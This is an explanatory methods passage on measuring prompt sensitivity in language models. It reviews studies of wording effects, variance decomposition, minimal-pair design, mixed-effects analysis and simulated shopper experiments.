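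### Reading a probability and asking for a judgement

The failure of probability ranking on benchmarks seems to conflict with an older result. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities with prompting it for a judgement, and found that the probabilities were generally the better measure of its linguistic knowledge.

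Hu and Levy's preprint *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models' linguistic generalizations* illustrates the difference with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can give a model only those words and check whether "are" is more probable than "is" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but training doesn't guarantee this. To answer the question, the model has to treat the phrase as something being discussed, work out what the question means and put the result in the requested form. The two prompts are also different documents, so their natural continuations can differ.

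Hu and Levy tested six models on predicting a sentence's last word, choosing the more plausible of two words, and judging grammar. In one grammar test, they compared the probabilities a model gave to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They then showed the model both sentences and asked it to choose one by answering 1 or 2. Measuring probabilities directly usually worked at least as well as asking, and the less a question resembled ordinary word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurements. A wrong answer to a question about grammar is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the grammatical rule.

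*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) builds on this comparison and concludes that the extra demands hide more of what smaller models can do than of what larger ones can. If two models of different sizes respond differently to a reworded question, the cause could therefore be the difficulty of the question format rather than the cue.

The apparent conflict with the benchmark results arises because the researcher is reading a different kind of probability. In the cabinet example, the researcher reads the probabilities of "is" and "are" at a point where the model would naturally write one of them. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the software reads the probability of a letter at a point where the model may be about to write "The answer is" or a line of reasoning. The letter's probability then depends on how likely the model is to skip this preamble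 as well as on the answer it would give, and changing the template can make skipping the preamble more or less likely.

The probability a model gives an option depends on how the test phrases that option. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored several paraphrases of every option and kept the most probable one. This narrowed the gaps between languages by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the ARC questions. It also reduced them in open models with up to 120 billion parameters, so using a larger model doesn't remove the problem.

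### What clearer instructions remove

Many early sensitivity tests used underspecified prompts, which leave open what the task is or which answers are allowed. A prompt for classifying film reviews might contain only the review and the word "Sentiment". *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared minimal prompts like this one with instruction prompts, which state the task and list the possible labels. The study tested ten wordings of each prompt type on five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

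On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 2 to 3% on average across the instruction prompts and by 20 to 30% across the minimal ones. Average accuracy was only about 3% higher with instructions, so they mainly made accuracy more consistent.

This may be because the labels typically had probabilities between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−31</sup> after a minimal prompt, and the most probable tokens had nothing to do with the task. Probability ranking still selected a label, but all the options were words that the model was very unlikely to write. Across prompts, the labels' average probability correlated with accuracy at 0.76 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, but only at 0.34 in LLaMA-2-13B. Some models did well even though the label probabilities were tiny, so ranking can still be useful when the probabilities are low.

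Instruction prompts did worse than minimal ones with every model on AG News, a news classification task, and with LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B on all three text classification tasks. They also increased the variation in several cases, mostly with base models. Adding two solved examples per label improved results more consistently than instructions did.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit. When Pecher and colleagues couldn't find ten sufficiently different prompts of one kind, which happened mostly with instruction prompts, they had GPT-4o write more based on the existing ones. They discarded prompts that were too similar, but the instruction prompts may still have resembled one another more than the minimal prompts did.

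To see whether minimal prompts affect only the output or also the processing before it, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the correct label from each layer's internal activations. On the two simpler text classification tasks, the classifier did about equally well with either kind of prompt, so the model contained the information needed for the answer, but the minimal prompt failed to bring it out. On multiple-choice questions, the classifier's accuracy was about 10% lower with minimal prompts and varied more between wordings, so those prompts had also disrupted the earlier processing.

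*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of 132,000 prompt variations. Prompts with higher average performance were also more stable when their style changed, and stable prompts tended to contain explicit directions and specialist terms. The link between performance and stability may be partly arithmetic, since a score near 100% has little room to vary.

These results fit the prediction that more context should reduce sensitivity, provided the task counts as part of the context. *Prompting the Unknown* (2024) makes the connection explicit by dividing the uncertainty of a response into four parts:

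- failure to infer the intended concept from the prompt
- the model's limited ability to form a suitable reply
- randomness in the task itself, as with a coin toss
- the many ways to phrase the same reply

Clearer instructions should reduce the first part, and a judge that accepts any correct phrasing keeps the last from affecting the score.

Even so, the experiment by Pecher and colleagues gives the inference account only limited support. Listing the labels specifies the task, but it also makes the label words more probable, which makes the ranking more reliable without any inference about context. The instructions also left out who was asking and why. If a colon changes the answer because the task is unclear, the sensitivity reveals something about which tasks the model treats as likely, but it doesn't show that the model infers a hurried beginner wrote the prompt.

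### Dividing the remaining variation

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested models that had clear instructions. They told each model to analyse the question, reason if it wished and put the letter of its answer inside a marked field. They then altered the questions in ways meant to preserve the correct answer, and divided the variation in the results into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var<sub>D</sub>(E<sub>P</sub>[Y | D]) + E<sub>D</sub>[Var<sub>P</sub>(Y | D)]

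Here Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question, and P is the version of the prompt. Var is the variance, which measures how spread out values are, and E is an average. The first term is large when some questions are consistently easier than others. The second is large when the model gets the same question right with some versions of the prompt and wrong with others. The brittleness score is the second term as a share of the total.

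Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with every version of the prompt, 20 wrong with every version, and 20 right with half of the versions. The total variance is 0.21, of which 0.05 comes from the prompt, so the brittleness score is 24%. A better model gets 90 questions right every time and 10 right half the time. Its prompt variance is only 0.025, but its total variance is also lower, at 0.0475, so its score is 53%. A high brittleness score can therefore mean that a model changes its answers often, or that few questions are consistently too hard for it.

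In the actual tests, changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Typing errors and other word-level changes | Padding with quotation marks, spaces or new lines | Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | Paraphrase |
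|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The word-level changes were severe. By default, each word had a 50% chance of receiving a typing error. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step only slightly reduced the average loss from the most harmful of these changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

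Some of the remaining variation is probably still a scoring artefact. With solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33% on the unaltered questions and 11% after the researchers added quotation marks around them. Guessing would give roughly 20 to 25%, so the software probably failed to find many of the lost answers in the marked field. In a programming test, the researchers split words in the prompt, and models copied the splits into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number". The logic was intact, but the programs didn't run, and Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37% to under 1%. Unlike the missed answers, the copying is genuine model behaviour, but the score makes it look like a loss of programming ability.

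The figures for prompt variance are also upper limits. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so any random variation between runs counts as an effect of the prompt.

Paraphrasing did little harm to most models. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, though with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 12.4. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found something similar when it asked four models which of two things they would deal with first, such as a watercolour left out in the rain or a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. It detected no reliable change in how often the models chose the living subject across 262 reworded questions.

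This doesn't settle whether wording cues matter, because the paraphrases may not contain the relevant ones. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases for Brittlebench, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may standardise the language. A language model is likely to correct lower-case letters and missing punctuation when it rewrites a prompt, which removes the evidence that the writer is a beginner in a hurry. Their checks on meaning don't cover this kind of evidence either. A judge found that 99.8% of the riskiest word-level changes kept the information needed to answer the question, but a heavily misspelt question can have the same answer as a neat one and still give a different impression of its author.

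### Separating purpose from phrasing

Brittlebench compares different questions with different versions of the same question. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, instead ask how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from what the user wants and how much from how the user says it. In one of their tasks, the user asks for the cost of shipping some boxes from San Francisco to Chicago. A different number of boxes counts as a different intent, and a reworded question counts as a different articulation of the same intent. The framework has three parts:

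IS = Var<sub>I</sub>(E[v | I])

AS = E<sub>I</sub>[Var<sub>p|I</sub>(E[v | p])]

MU = E<sub>I</sub>[E<sub>p|I</sub>(Var(v | p))]

In these formulas, v is the model's estimate, rescaled so that its total variance is 1, I is the intent and p is the exact prompt. Intent sensitivity (IS) measures how much the average estimate changes with the number of boxes. Articulation sensitivity (AS) measures how much it changes between phrasings when the number stays the same. Model uncertainty (MU) measures how much the estimate still varies when the model receives the same prompt repeatedly. The three add up to 1.

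Kunievsky and Evans used 24 tasks with 12 intents each, ten paraphrases of each intent and 25 answers to each prompt. They produced the paraphrases by translating each request through a chain of other languages and back into English. The repeated answers let them separate random variation from the effect of phrasing, which Brittlebench couldn't do. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest of the five models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and about 50% in the three larger ones (12 to 70 billion).

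The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing, so one of the paper's measures, IS / (IS + AS), was higher for the small models. This doesn't show that the small models understood users better, because a model can score high on the measure when its answers hardly respond to the request at all. For example, if intent (IS) accounts for 20% of a small model's variation and phrasing (AS) for 2%, the measure is 0.91. If the figures for a large model are 50% and 15%, it is 0.77. Kunievsky and Evans correct for this with an index, the harmonic mean of the measure and IS, which is 0.33 for the small model and 0.61 for the large one.

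"Intent" has a narrow meaning here. Changing the number of boxes tests whether a model adjusts its estimate to a stated quantity, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can work out an unstated purpose. Human checks found that the paraphrases largely preserved the meaning of the prompts, but any change in meaning would count as sensitivity to phrasing. The researchers argue that this affects the absolute figures more than the comparison between models, since every model received the same prompts.

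Other researchers have adapted the same idea to different kinds of answer:

- *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) applies it to opinions on a seven-point scale. With only an original statement and one rewrite, sensitivity to phrasing becomes half the squared difference between their average ratings, averaged over all statements.
- *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) applies a two-part version to free text by measuring how far apart the answers are in meaning. The share that comes from paraphrasing is its measure of sensitivity.
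- *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares variation between repeated answers, between 30 wordings and between models. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than any in Brittlebench. When a model refuses to answer, the method records its variation as undefined, because counting it as zero would make refusal look like perfect stability.

All these methods treat low sensitivity to phrasing as the ideal, and Kunievsky and Evans suggest that larger models are more sensitive because of overfitting, or reliance on accidental patterns in their training text. But they also note that tone and word choice often go together with a writer's personality, mood or habits of communication, so a model can learn to associate them with different responses. This is nearly the mechanism that Holtzman and Tan propose. A larger model that has learnt more of these associations should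 respond more to phrasing, so the inference account would predict the same increase that Kunievsky and Evans attribute to overfitting. The size of AS can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it adds up the effects of all the paraphrases regardless of what each implies about the writer.

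## How to design and analyse a prompt experiment

To find out which features of a prompt's wording matter, and why, an experimenter has to decide beforehand what to change, keep everything else the same, and repeat the comparison over enough wordings that the result doesn't depend on one sentence.

### From hypothesis to minimal pair

A hypothesis needs to state how and why wording affects the answer, because almost any result would fit "wording affects the answer". For the sourdough request, one hypothesis is that careless typing makes a model's answers shorter and simpler because the model treats it as evidence that the writer is a hurried beginner. A rival is that careless typing breaks words into unfamiliar tokens, which disrupts the model's processing whoever the writer is. Under both hypotheses, removing the capitals and punctuation should change the answer, so that comparison can't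 distinguish them. Adding the sentence "I bake for a living" to the request can, because it should remove most of the effect of careless typing only if the model infers a beginner.

The experimenter then writes minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in one chosen feature and are otherwise identical. The original two sourdough requests don't qualify. One lacks capitals and punctuation, but it also lacks the word "My", has "smells like" for "smells of", and ends "do i do" where the other has "should I do". Any of these could have shortened the answer. A proper pair would be:

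- My sourdough starter smells of nail varnish remover. What should I do?
- my sourdough starter smells of nail varnish remover what should i do

Even this pair changes capitals and punctuation together, which is fine for a hypothesis about careless typing but not for one about punctuation.

A control edit changes about as many tokens as the edit being tested, but should have no effect if the hypothesis is true. Here, the control could break the request over several lines, as if it had been pasted from an email. If the line breaks shorten the answers as much as the careless typing does, there is no reason to attribute the shorter answers to the model inferring a hurried beginner. Any control can change the inferred context in ways the experimenter didn't intend, so two or three different controls are safer than one.

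### Crossing two factors

Adding "I bake for a living" to both prompts in the pair gives four prompts that cross how the writer types with whether the request states an occupation. The table uses invented answer lengths, in words, to show what each hypothesis might predict.

| Prompt | If the model infers a beginner | If the typing disrupts processing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful typing | 400 | 400 |
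| Careless typing | 150 | 150 |
| Careful typing, professional baker | 420 | 420 |
| Careless typing, professional baker | 400 | 170 |

The typing effect should fall from 250 words to 20 if the inference hypothesis is right, and stay at 250 if the disruption hypothesis is right. Distinguishing the hypotheses requires testing the difference between the two typing effects, known as the interaction. The interaction combines the uncertainty of four averages, while a simple comparison combines two, so estimating it with the same precision takes about twice as many answers per prompt, or four times as many in total.

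The baker's sentence also makes the prompt longer, which might weaken the typing effect regardless of what the sentence says. The experimenter can check for this by adding a pair with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as "It rained here all week". Crossing also works for causes that usually occur together. To separate capitals from punctuation, for example, the experimenter writes the prompt with both, with neither, and with each alone.

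Before collecting data, the experimenter fixes the model version, the sampling settings, the number of answers and the scoring rule. Otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting them until an effect appears. Publishing the plan in advance (preregistration) and keeping some wordings back for a final test both guard against this. Each answer should come from a fresh session, because earlier answers in a conversation become part of the prompt for later ones. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the fresh session as its experimental unit. Providers can also change a hosted model during a study, so alternating between conditions is better than running one on Monday and the other on Friday.

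### Why wordings are a sample

The hypothesis concerns careless typing in general, but the experiment can only use particular requests. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* uses an imaginary brain-imaging study to illustrate the problem. If a brain region responded more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", the researchers would want to report that it responds more to nouns than to verbs. But those six words also differ in length, familiarity and many other ways, so supporting the broader claim requires a sample of nouns and verbs and statistics that treat them as a sample.

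The psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Researchers checked whether their results would hold for new participants, but analysed their words and sentences as if no others existed. Forster and Dickinson later ran simulations, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, in which the usual tests could produce false positives at more than ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. Tal Yarkoni widened the argument in *The generalizability crisis* (2020), writing that psychologists routinely treat participants as a sample but seldom do the same for the stimuli, tasks or research sites they also mean to generalise over. As a result, their written conclusions are much broader than their statistics support.

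Prompt experiments can commit the fallacy at two levels. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* applies it to studies that treat one sampled answer as typical of a prompt, and so mistake sampling variation for an effect of the prompt. Studies can also treat one prompt as typical of a whole condition, and sampling more answers to that prompt doesn't fix this error.

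Not every study needs to generalise beyond the prompts it tests. A company that will only ever use one prompt can test that prompt alone, but a claim about how careless typing affects a model needs evidence from more than one request. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent, and says each needs its own estimate of uncertainty.

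### The cost of using one wording

Suppose a condition contains k wordings, and the experimenter collects n answers to each. The variance of the condition's mean is then

Var(mean) = s²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn)

Here p is the average probability of the behaviour under study, and s is the spread between wordings, meaning the standard deviation of that probability from one wording to another. The first term comes from the luck of which wordings the experimenter happened to write, and the second from the luck of sampling answers. More answers per wording shrink only the second term. (The formula slightly overstates the second term when wordings differ, by 4% in the case below.)

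Say a model gives a beginner's answer 46% of the time after careful typing and 54% after careless typing, an effect of 8 percentage points. The spread between wordings is 10 points, and the experimenter can collect 1,000 answers per condition. For now, each condition has its own separately written wordings, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two conditions' variances. The square root of that sum is the standard error. The effect divided by the standard error is z, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when z is above about 2.

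| Wordings per condition | Answers per wording | Standard error of the difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ignoring the spread between wordings | 1,000 | 2.2 points | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 14.3 points | 0.6 |
| 5 | 200 | 6.7 points | 1.2 |
| 20 | 50 | 3.9 points | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.6 points | 3.0 |

With one wording per condition, the result looks overwhelming if the experimenter leaves out the first term, but it provides almost no evidence once that term is included. Even if careless typing had no effect, an experimenter who compared two single wordings without that term would still get a "significant" difference about 76% of the time.

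Using twenty wordings instead of one requires no more answers in total, though somebody has to write the wordings. Even twenty is on the low side. The z of 2.1 is the average the experiment would give, so a real 8-point effect would reach significance only a little more than half the time. Raising that rate to about 80% takes roughly 60 wordings with the same 1,000 answers.

The number of wordings needed depends on s, the spread between wordings, which varies widely between tasks. The four MMLU prompts that Messing tested differed in accuracy by at most 1.4 points, which suggests a spread of about 0.7 points. At that spread, a single wording would give a z of about 3.3 in the case above. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's spread across templates was 28 points when answers were scored by probability ranking and 0.5 points when another model judged them, so a better scoring method can improve precision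 more than dozens of extra wordings.

A single wording is not enough to estimate s, so Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies everything likely to matter, then calculating where more data would help most. In a test of how models grade the safety of answers, the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%, so adding more wordings would have helped little. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, standard errors calculated without accounting for such choices were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

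### Pairing and mixed-effects models

The table applies when the two conditions use unrelated wordings. Minimal pairs work better because each request appears in both conditions, typed carefully in one and carelessly in the other. If a topic draws simple answers however the request is typed, it affects both conditions equally and its effect cancels out. Schuurman (2011) summarises a similar response to Clark's argument in psycholinguistics, where work by Jeroen Raaijmakers and others shows that carefully matching materials greatly reduces the bias.

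The effect itself still varies from one request to another. Careless typing might change a baking answer by 12 points and a tax answer by 3. If this variation has a standard deviation of 5 points, 20 pairs with 50 answers to each prompt give a standard error of 2.5 points and a z of 3.2, compared with 2.1 for unpaired wordings. A single pair with 1,000 answers to each prompt gives a z of only about 1.5.

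A mixed-effects model extends this to experiments in which both wordings and questions vary. It estimates the log odds of the behaviour as

log odds = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub> × condition + u<sub>wording</sub> + v<sub>question</sub>

The condition is 0 or 1, and b<sub>1</sub> is the average effect of the feature. The terms u and v are adjustments for each wording and each question, which the model treats as random draws from a larger population. This form of the model assumes that the feature has the same effect in every wording. If the effect is likely to vary, the model should include that variation, because leaving it out will make the estimate of b<sub>1</sub> look more certain than it is.

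Accounting for the relationship between versions of the same problem can change an experiment's conclusions. In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) made 50 new versions of each of 100 school-level maths word problems by changing names and numbers. Models did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the original 25 models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Because versions of the same problem are not independent, they included a random effect for each original problem and estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole problems. Performance changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models, even before correcting for multiple tests.

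They also found a confound in the new versions, which tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning. After they added the size of the numbers to the statistical model, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases.

Długosz and colleagues then tested the eight models with four other prompt formats. For five of the models, the drop wasn't significant in any of these formats. This suggests that the original result depended partly on one prompt format, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Models chosen for showing a large drop will tend to show a smaller one on a second test even if the format stays the same, and a non-significant drop can still be real.

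### Changing only a label

Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, used prompts that were close to minimal pairs. They took 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. For each question, they picked one wrong option and inserted a sentence above the question stating that this option was the answer. They changed only the label in front of the sentence, for instance from "Reference:" to "Example:", and kept the sentence, its position and the final instruction the same. They counted how often the model chose that wrong option, which excluded most ordinary mistakes.

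| Model | Accuracy without the inserted sentence | Adopted the wrong answer, no label | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

Every question appeared under every label, so the labels can be compared question by question. GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer under "Instruction:" but not under "Example:" on 421 questions, and did the reverse on none. Near-ties can't explain this gap. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching the label from "Instruction:" to "Example:" lowered the log probability of the wrong option, relative to the correct one, by 14.9.

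The experiment also included a meaningless label, "Zorple:", as a control, and it produced the highest adoption in Llama-3-8B, 88.4%. Since this label raised adoption by 15 points over no label, the 12-point rise under "Instruction:" is no evidence that Llama-3-8B treats instructions as authoritative. The drop to 32.0% under "Example:" needs another explanation, because the control raised adoption. A natural reading is that an example shows the form of an answer and has no bearing on the current question. Other labels that mark something as an illustration also gave lower adoption, which fits this reading.

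Zhu and colleagues also tested each label with different final instructions. When the instruction was to answer from the reference above, GPT-5.5's adoption rate rose to 26.8% under "Example:" but was 99.6% under "Reference:". Explicitly asking the model to use the inserted text therefore weakened the label's effect but did not remove it.

They also tested whether models respond to the role a label gives a sentence or merely to the word "Example". To do so, they put one label inside another:

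- "Reference:" alone gave 82.6% adoption, and "Example:" alone gave 11.0%.
- "Example:" around "Reference:" gave 28.2%.
- "Reference:" around "Example:" gave 26.2%.
- "Example:" around "Instruction:" gave 5.8%.

Zhu and colleagues take these results as evidence against a simple keyword trigger. The similar results for the two orders of "Example:" and "Reference:" are weak evidence, because they would also occur if each word raised or lowered adoption by a fixed amount wherever it stood. The last result is more useful evidence, because fixed amounts can't explain why "Instruction:" produced more adoption than "Reference:" when each was used alone, but less inside an example.

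The design gives strong evidence that the label caused the change, and good evidence that "Example:" lowers adoption because of its meaning. The size of the effect elsewhere is much less certain, because the 500 questions all shared one main wording of the inserted sentence, "The answer is" followed by an option. Across six wordings in Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the strongest label and "Example:" was only 13 points, compared with 73 between "Instruction:" and "Example:" in the main test. For GPT-5.5, the gap between those two labels fell from 84 points to 16 when the wrong answer appeared in a short passage. On arithmetic word problems, where the model has to work out the answer, a misleading earlier solution had no effect on GPT-5.5.

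### Measuring the direction of a change

A prompt can also change a model's answers without favouring any particular one. Kim and colleagues designed their prompts to separate changes in general from changes in a predicted direction. They gave models a premise and a hypothesis and asked whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). A baseline prompt asked for that judgement, and three others, which they call frames, each stressed one of the labels. For example, the contradiction frame told the model to "Focus on whether the premise contains information that makes the hypothesis false."

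Frame sensitivity is the share of examples that received at least two different labels across the four prompts. Bias shift compares how often the model gave a label under the frame that stressed it and under the baseline:

BiasShift<sub>c</sub> = P(label c | frame for c) − P(label c | baseline)

| Model | Frame sensitivity | Shift towards entailment | Shift towards contradiction | Shift towards neutral |
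|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 57% | +23.8 points | +13.4 points | +26.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | +0.2 points | +8.0 points | +16.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | −4.6 points | +10.4 points | +23.6 points |

Frame sensitivity is hard to interpret by itself. It goes up with the number of prompts, and four paraphrases of the baseline would also produce some disagreement. Kim and colleagues didn't measure that disagreement, so part of the 57% may not be due to the frames. Bias shift is more informative because the hypothesis predicts its sign. Seven of the nine shifts were clearly positive, one was close to zero, and one was negative.

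A positive shift may mean that the model identified more real contradictions, or only that it answered "contradiction" more often. The study also reports recall, the share of true cases of each label that the model found, which helps distinguish the two. The three labels were about equally common, so if a model switched answers to "contradiction" indiscriminately, about a third of the additional ones would be correct. For SmolLM2, 5.2 of the 13.4 additional points were correct, or 39%, which is close to indiscriminate. For Mistral, 8.8 of 10.4 points were correct, or 85%, so the contradiction frame made it more accurate on such cases. The uncertainty frame led Qwen to answer "neutral" more often, but only 2.6 of the 16.2 additional points were correct, or 16%, which is worse than indiscriminate switching would produce.

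These results show that four particular prompts moved three small models' answers, mostly in the expected direction. They don't establish that the frames in general have this effect, because each frame had only one wording. For example, Mistral's negative shift may have occurred because the entailment frame asked whether the premise gave "enough support", and "enough" set a higher standard for answering entailment. A second wording without that word might have made the shift positive. The study's confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty, since one can't estimate how much the effect varies between wordings from a single wording per frame. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing families of paraphrases.

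The baseline isn't a strict minimal pair with the frames either, because it lists all three possible relations and each frame mentions only one. Part of the shift could therefore come from leaving out the other two. A control frame could begin with the same words but stress something irrelevant, such as whether the premise mentions a place. With about 20 wordings of each frame and of this control, researchers could use the same two measures to test whether a frame's meaning changes answers.

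## When a change of wording changes more than intended

The two prompts in a minimal pair differ in one feature, but that difference may change several of the model's assumptions. A model that infers unstated context from wording can respond to one new fact by revising its guesses about others, and any of those revisions could have changed the answer. The inferences that make prompt sensitivity informative can therefore also confound the experiment. The clearest demonstration comes from market research, where companies and academics have begun asking language models what customers would buy.

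### A simulated shopper

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, to act as a customer in a grocery shop. Each prompt named a product and its price and asked whether the customer would buy it. The researchers tested 40 products, such as Coca-Cola and cough drops, at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price, and sampled 50 answers for each of the 440 combinations.

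They also surveyed 1,000 people, recruited to represent the US population, and excluded nine under rules fixed in advance. Each person answered a similar question about all 40 products, with a random price for each. People were less willing to buy at higher prices. The model's demand curve was an inverted U, with purchases rising at first as the price went up and falling only later. It kept this shape when the researchers left out the price of zero, which is probably rare in training text.

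Other prompts left a blank for the model to fill in, such as the price the customer paid last time. When the current price was higher, the model filled in a higher past price, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date. These guesses are reasonable, since these things tend to go together in real shops, but the experiment was meant to change only the current price.

Such guesses can distort a demand curve. Suppose each extra dollar on a product's price lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points, and each extra dollar on a competitor's price raises it by 10. If the model assumes that the competitor's price rises by 70 cents for every extra dollar on the product's, demand falls by only 3 points per dollar. If it assumes a rise of $1.20, demand rises by 2 points per dollar, and customers appear to prefer paying more.

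Gui and Toubia showed that the model's guesses change with the price and that its demand curve has the wrong shape. They didn't show directly that the changing guesses cause the wrong shape, because their main comparison used separate prompts for the blanks and the purchases. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) adds some evidence that they do. It reports reproducing the inverted U with GPT-4o and finding reasoning in which the model treated a price of zero as a pricing error.

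The inverted U doesn't always appear. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), simulated demand for Pampers nappies mostly fell as their price rose. The prompt said that the customer had come to the shop to buy nappies, and the model chose among competing brands. Either detail might have left the model less to infer from the price.

### Observing a price and setting one

Gui and Toubia explain the problem with a distinction from the study of cause and effect:

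- **P(Y | D)** is the probability of a purchase, Y, when the price happens to be D.
- **P(Y | do(D))** is the probability of a purchase when someone sets the price to D and leaves the other influences on the purchase as they were.

Bottled water costs more at an airport than in a supermarket, and thirsty travellers buy it anyway. Sales records could therefore show high prices alongside high sales, even though a supermarket that raised its price would sell less. A model given a price and asked for a decision could predict either what people do where that price is usually charged or what they would do if only the price changed. Models learn mostly from text about prices that nobody set at random, so Gui and Toubia think it plausible that they make the first prediction when the researcher wants the second. An observed price changes the probabilities of the contexts in the mixture formula, but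 a price known to be random shouldn't.

Gui and Toubia define a prompting strategy, s, as a rule that assigns a prompt to each question a researcher might ask. The strategy is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers receive the same prompt:

s(q<sub>1</sub>) = s(q<sub>2</sub>) = p

Therefore, no model, however capable, can answer both questions correctly. The model receives only p, so any response that is right for one question is wrong for the other.

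The proof is sound but doesn't show which question a model will answer. Almost any short prompt is also ambiguous between some pair of questions, so the definition is most useful when the researcher can specify both questions and has reason to expect their answers to differ.

Adding detail can make a prompt more ambiguous. In one of Gui and Toubia's examples, a customer who has just read an article about sugar and health sees a pack of Coke with its price, sugar content and a soda tax. The same prompt could belong to an experiment on the price, the article or the sugar content, and each would hold different things constant.

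### Adding facts to the prompt

An obvious remedy is to state the background facts, or covariates, that the model would otherwise guess. Gui and Toubia had the model invent 500 customers for each product, each with an age, income, occupation and other details, and then showed the same customers every price. This brought the demand curve closer to the human one but didn't fully correct it.

For Coca-Cola, the prompt also gave the price of a competing product as $8.26, which was Coke's own regular price. The simulated customers then bought Coke whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice a competitor's price, and they care about other things too. Stating the price stopped the model from guessing it, but also made it decisive. Psychologists call this excessive attention to a mentioned fact focalism. It is less of a problem in ordinary data analysis,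 because researchers adjust for covariates after people have made their choices, whereas covariates in a prompt help to produce the choice.

In another test, Gui and Toubia described real survey participants to the model and added facts about them in 12 stages. The table shows the mean absolute error (the average gap between the simulated and human purchase probabilities) at some of these stages.

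| Latest addition to the prompt | Total facts | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 14 | 0.225 |
| How readily the person spends money | 15 | 0.097 |
| Impatience (two measures) | 17 | 0.099 |
| Risk aversion | 18 | 0.141 |
| Numeracy | 21 | 0.171 |
| Environmental attitudes | 25 | 0.203 |
| Five personality traits | 30 | 0.193 |

Gui and Toubia suggest that focalism caused the later increase in error. But they added the facts in one fixed order, so the number of facts and their content changed together. The large drop in error came from adding the measure most obviously related to shopping, and the largest increase came from adding risk aversion. The error with all 30 facts was still lower than with the first 14. Which facts the prompt includes may therefore matter more than how many, and adding them in several random orders would help settle this.

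Personal details don't reliably help in other tasks either. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) removed such details from descriptions of simulated people and found no consistent effect on how well three models matched human answers. With Qwen3-32B, removing the demographic facts made the match worse, but also removing the personality traits improved it.

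### Describing the experiment

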